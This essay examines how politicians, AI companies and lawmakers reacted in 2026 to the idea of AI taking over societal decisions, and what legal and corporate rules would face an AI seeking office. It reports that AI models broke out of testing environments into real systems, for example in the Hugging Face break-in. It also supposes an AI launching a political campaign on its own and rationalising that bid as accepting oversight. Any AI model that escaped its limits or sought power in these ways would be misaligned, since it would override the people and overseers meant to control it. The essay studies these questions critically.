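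Anyone planning to give an AI real power over public money could learn from Rama's mistake of calling his system a "minister". MPs objected to the title, and 39 of them challenged the presidential decree it required in court. The United Arab Emirates gave its own cabinet system the more modest title of advisory member. If the Albanian government had quietly installed a "bid evaluation module" in the procurement office instead, it would have needed no decree, and the MPs would have had nothing to challenge in court.

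## How politicians, companies and lawmakers reacted in 2026

Albanian MPs went to court over a minister with almost no power, and in November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies fell out over an opinion that some employees of one company reportedly held. These employees were said to believe that people should eventually decide to give AI systems authority over society's choices, which critics call a handover. No AI had asked for this authority, but the dispute is still one of the better clues to how powerful people would react if one did.

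### A month of argument

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. He adapted it into an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published as his personal opinion. Ball thinks many people in AI expect human primacy to end but rarely admit it. He reasons that competition pushes owners to let AI run their companies until people lose control of commerce and perhaps of politics, an argument close to Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment.

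Ball opposes this outcome, but a few people defend a version of it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks where most of humanity would get to consent. Others expect a handover without wanting it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence exists, and he feared extinction more.

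The subject reached a much larger audience on 25 November, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, Mills reported a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Supporters argue that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that the same reasoning applies to anything else AI demonstrably does better.

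Mills connected this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Mills also cited an old company slide, revealed during litigation, that promised a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

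Rival executives had already begun to object. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* reports that he also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice" was "a terrible sales pitch". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that he wanted companies to guard against accidental and intentional transfers of control.

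Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, said that God gave dominion over the earth "to humanity, not to robots" (Curi, 2026, *The people who are supposed to be helping to protect us*). He thinks voters hate AI because they fear losing control.

Amodei replied to Axios the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, that would not justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

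Amodei then distinguished governing society from automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He supports automation in many cases because it can save lives, but he would consider limits on AI that builds its own successors because it might improve faster than people can control it. He would also consider slowing some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt.

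### Who was right about Anthropic?

The report and the denial are largely compatible, because Mills's main claim was about what some employees believe, while Amodei wrote mostly about his own beliefs. Axios later repeated that people familiar with the company's discussions considered the belief common, in an article republished in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its reporting and had covered Anthropic's response at length (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

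Amodei's old quotations are weaker evidence than the anonymous sources. Letting AI make safety-critical decisions could mean little more than letting it drive a car. The passage about distributing resources is closer to governing, since deciding who gets what is a large part of politics, but he presented it as only one possibility. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the Axios framing uncharitable and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic make it reasonable to infer that he supports a handover.

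Mowshowitz knows of only one plan for superintelligence that avoids both a handover and something at least as bad, which is not to build it. If he is right, an executive who sincerely rejects a handover may still be working towards one.

### Where a task becomes government

Amodei's distinction works well for extreme cases, since an AI taxi driver isn't governing anyone and an AI president would be. It is harder to apply to awarding public contracts, the job that Edi Rama first announced for Diella, because software could do the whole task and it is also one of the main things a government does. One possible test is whether the people affected can refuse the result. A patient can turn down a drug that an AI designed, but a company that loses a tender has to accept the decision or go to court.

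Amodei admits that there are many hard cases. He expects society, governments, companies and individual consumers to settle different ones, and thinks no single decision-maker should settle them all. This is sensible, but it leaves nobody responsible for judging the combined effect of those decisions. A city could let an AI schedule its buses and later let it draft the transport budget, and each step might look like ordinary automation. By contrast, an AI that asked to be mayor would be asking for something that Amodei, Altman and Wang have all already rejected.

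### Rivals with shares to sell

Commercial rivalry makes it hard to tell how much of the outrage was sincere. Anthropic's shares had started trading about a week before the Axios report and fell below their initial price on the day it appeared. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reports that Altman publicly questioned the safety of Anthropic's approach on 18 November, just before the listing. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks that "top AI executives" in Mills's report was largely code for a talking point that often comes from OpenAI.

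Amodei accused some rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they talk about human control while selling products that automate work just as Anthropic's do. Amodei headed a newly listed company facing a hostile public, so he had his own reasons to want the story to go away.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But the proposed limits could loosen over time, and the statement gives no figures for them.

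The rivals' stated positions are very close. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, and Amodei used the same words about giving AI control of government.

### Why mere talk provoked so much

These people gave up almost nothing by condemning a handover. The executives didn't have to delay a product, Moore didn't have to pass a law, and no voters were counting on a handover to improve their lives. A real AI candidate might promise shorter hospital queues, and politicians who opposed it would have to disappoint the people who believed the promise.

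The language also helped. Mills's report speaks both of "surrendering human free will", which few people would defend, and of a car that crashes less often, which many would. An AI seeking office would surely prefer the second description. Voters who had rejected a handover in principle could still accept a candidate who talked only about road deaths.

Moore's objection would probably be the strongest against a real AI candidate, because it concerns who is in charge and would apply even to an AI that governed well. He is also a potential presidential contender in 2028, so an AI in that race could be competing with him. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a poll in which 68% of Americans wanted humans to make all major decisions, so he would have a receptive audience.

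The companies' response would depend on whose model was campaigning. If it was Claude, OpenAI and Meta could present their own models as the obedient ones, and customers angry with Anthropic might switch. Anthropic would have strong reason to shut the campaign down within hours. That would be right if the AI was dangerous, but it would also let everyone treat the episode as one company's embarrassment.

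This reaction at least suggests that the people who run AI companies would not ignore an AI that asked to rule. They have already taken public positions, and journalists could quote their words back to them. Whether they would accept new limits on their own work is much less certain, though the aftermath of that summer's break-ins gives some indication.

### What the break-ins led to

OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got out of testing environments and into real computer systems. The best-known case was the Hugging Face break-in in July. Huamani (2026) writes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that by 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful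 than its best public one.

Political attention surged after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September and accused them of racing to build superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By Wednesday afternoon, members of Congress from both parties were calling for action, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator known for wanting to beat China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

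Coxon's resignation alarmed politicians more than the break-ins had. The break-ins had made people readier to listen to a warning, and Coxon told them how to interpret what had happened. Colleagues backed him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. An AI's open bid for power might also need insiders to explain it. A campaign website would persuade few people by itself, but an engineer at the company saying "we didn't tell it to do this, and we don't know why it did" might persuade many.

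In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). On 29 September, he and technology executives signed an accord at the White House that allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (Sloan, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Mowshowitz's *AI #188* mentions the phrase "morally binding". Congress left Washington until after the midterm elections without passing anything on the subject.

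The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Companies would probably not want to explain a missed deadline to the president, but missing one would not break the law.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
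|---|---|---|
| July and August | Companies pause some evaluations after the break-ins | None |
| 8 and 9 September | Coxon resigns, and members of Congress call for rules | None |
| September | Five governors issue executive orders or take other steps | Varies by state |
| 29 September | Trump and technology executives sign the accord | Voluntary |
| Mid-November | California sues OpenAI | A court could impose binding terms |
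| 18 November | California's governor presents an 85-page plan | Proposal |
| 22 November | The National Governors Association publishes principles | None |
| 3 December | Six companies accept deadlines for audits | Voluntary |

The accord came three weeks after Coxon's resignation, which is very fast for politics. The binding rules mostly came from elsewhere. California had already passed Senate Bill 53 in 2025, which requires companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents. L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom now wants disclosure rules to cover loss-of-control scenarios, including cases like the Hugging Face break-in. His plan also discusses whether a "kill switch" for rogue models is feasible. California is also suing OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards,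 and the suit could lead to a binding order over one of the break-ins.

The state rules may not last. The main bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, grew out of a draft that would override state AI laws for three years and bar states from regulating how companies develop models, though states could still regulate how people use AI. According to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought in late November that Congress could pass a measure by the end of the year. The governors want to keep their powers over how companies deploy AI and have called for independent audits of advanced models. A year of alarm about AI development could therefore end with stronger federal rules, or with states losing the power to regulate that development.

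Judging by the reactions in 2026, politicians would probably condemn an AI's open bid for power within two days, and companies might promise something within a month. A new law would take longer unless somebody had already drafted one.

### Could an AI stand in its own name?

Several laws already deny AI systems legal personhood, the status that lets a human being or a company own property, sign contracts and sue. Idaho passed such a ban in 2022 and Utah in 2024, so neither was a response to the events of 2026. Idaho's law covers AI together with animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah's also covers bodies of water, plants and astronomical objects. Legislators in both states seem to have been at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of nature as about AI systems seeking power.

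Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. Most Americans would probably approve, since 72% of respondents in the poll Teslo describes opposed legal rights for AI.

Laws that deny AI legal personhood do little to keep an AI out of office, because a separate rule already requires candidates to be human. Officials applied that rule in Wyoming and Colombia. Legal personhood alone would not qualify an AI to run, since companies have it and still cannot become mayor. In Utah, an AI would have been ineligible for governor before the 2024 law, and would remain so if the state repealed it.

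Personhood matters more to the rest of a campaign. A candidate has to rent offices, pay printers and accept donations, and an AI that cannot own a bank account needs somebody to do this for it. There may be a way around this. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American business law might let an AI control a limited liability company with no human members, which would be a legal person even though the AI was not. Ohio's bill seems aimed at this sort of arrangement, since it would bar an AI from managing a company.

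On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. He also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. His concern about responsibility applies even if AI systems have no legal personhood, since a mayor can avoid responsibility by telling angry residents that "the AI decided."

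### What the companies' rules cover

An AI company can act faster than a legislature because it can cut off access the same day. OpenAI did this in 2024 when it shut down the public version of VIC for breaking its rules against political campaigning. In 2025, Anthropic replaced its broad restrictions on campaign material with narrower bans on deceptive uses and on targeting voters. An AI candidate that said it was an AI would be less likely to break these narrower rules than one that pretended to be human.

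Both sets of rules apply to customers. A company can suspend the account of a customer who asks a model to run for the Senate, but if the model starts the campaign by itself, the customer may have done nothing wrong, and the company has to rely on training and monitoring. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. But a model could argue that asking for people's votes submits it to their oversight. That argument would be weaker if the model won, because it would then have authority over some of the officials who are supposed to oversee it.

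| Rule | An AI standing in its own name | A person who promises to obey an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates must be human (Wyoming, Colombia) | Stops it | Allows it |
| Personhood bans (Idaho and Utah) | Make campaigning harder | Allow it |
| Ohio's House Bill 469 (proposed) | Would also stop it from managing a company | Would allow it |
| OpenAI's campaigning rules, as applied in 2024 | Stop it on OpenAI's services, if OpenAI notices | Same, but Miller got around them |
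| Anthropic's 2025 rules | Stop deception and voter targeting | Same |
| White House accord | No known effect | No known effect |

### The person out in front

A person who ran for office on an AI's behalf would get past most of these rules. Banning candidates from promising to obey an AI would be difficult, because they promise to follow many other things, such as party programmes, religious teachings and opinion polls.

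Some constitutions make a politician's promise to obey an AI unenforceable. Germany's Basic Law says that members of parliament are not bound by orders or instructions and answer only to their conscience, so a German MP elected to obey a chatbot could ignore it. This is a weakness for an AI that relies on a human front, because the person could change their mind once in office, as Victor Miller could have. But the same freedom allows an MP to obey the chatbot every time.

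A disclosure rule would be easier to write than a ban. It could require officials who regularly use an AI to make decisions to publish its recommendations alongside what they actually did. Voters could then count how often an official had rejected the AI's advice. If that never happened in four years, they would know that they had in effect elected the AI.
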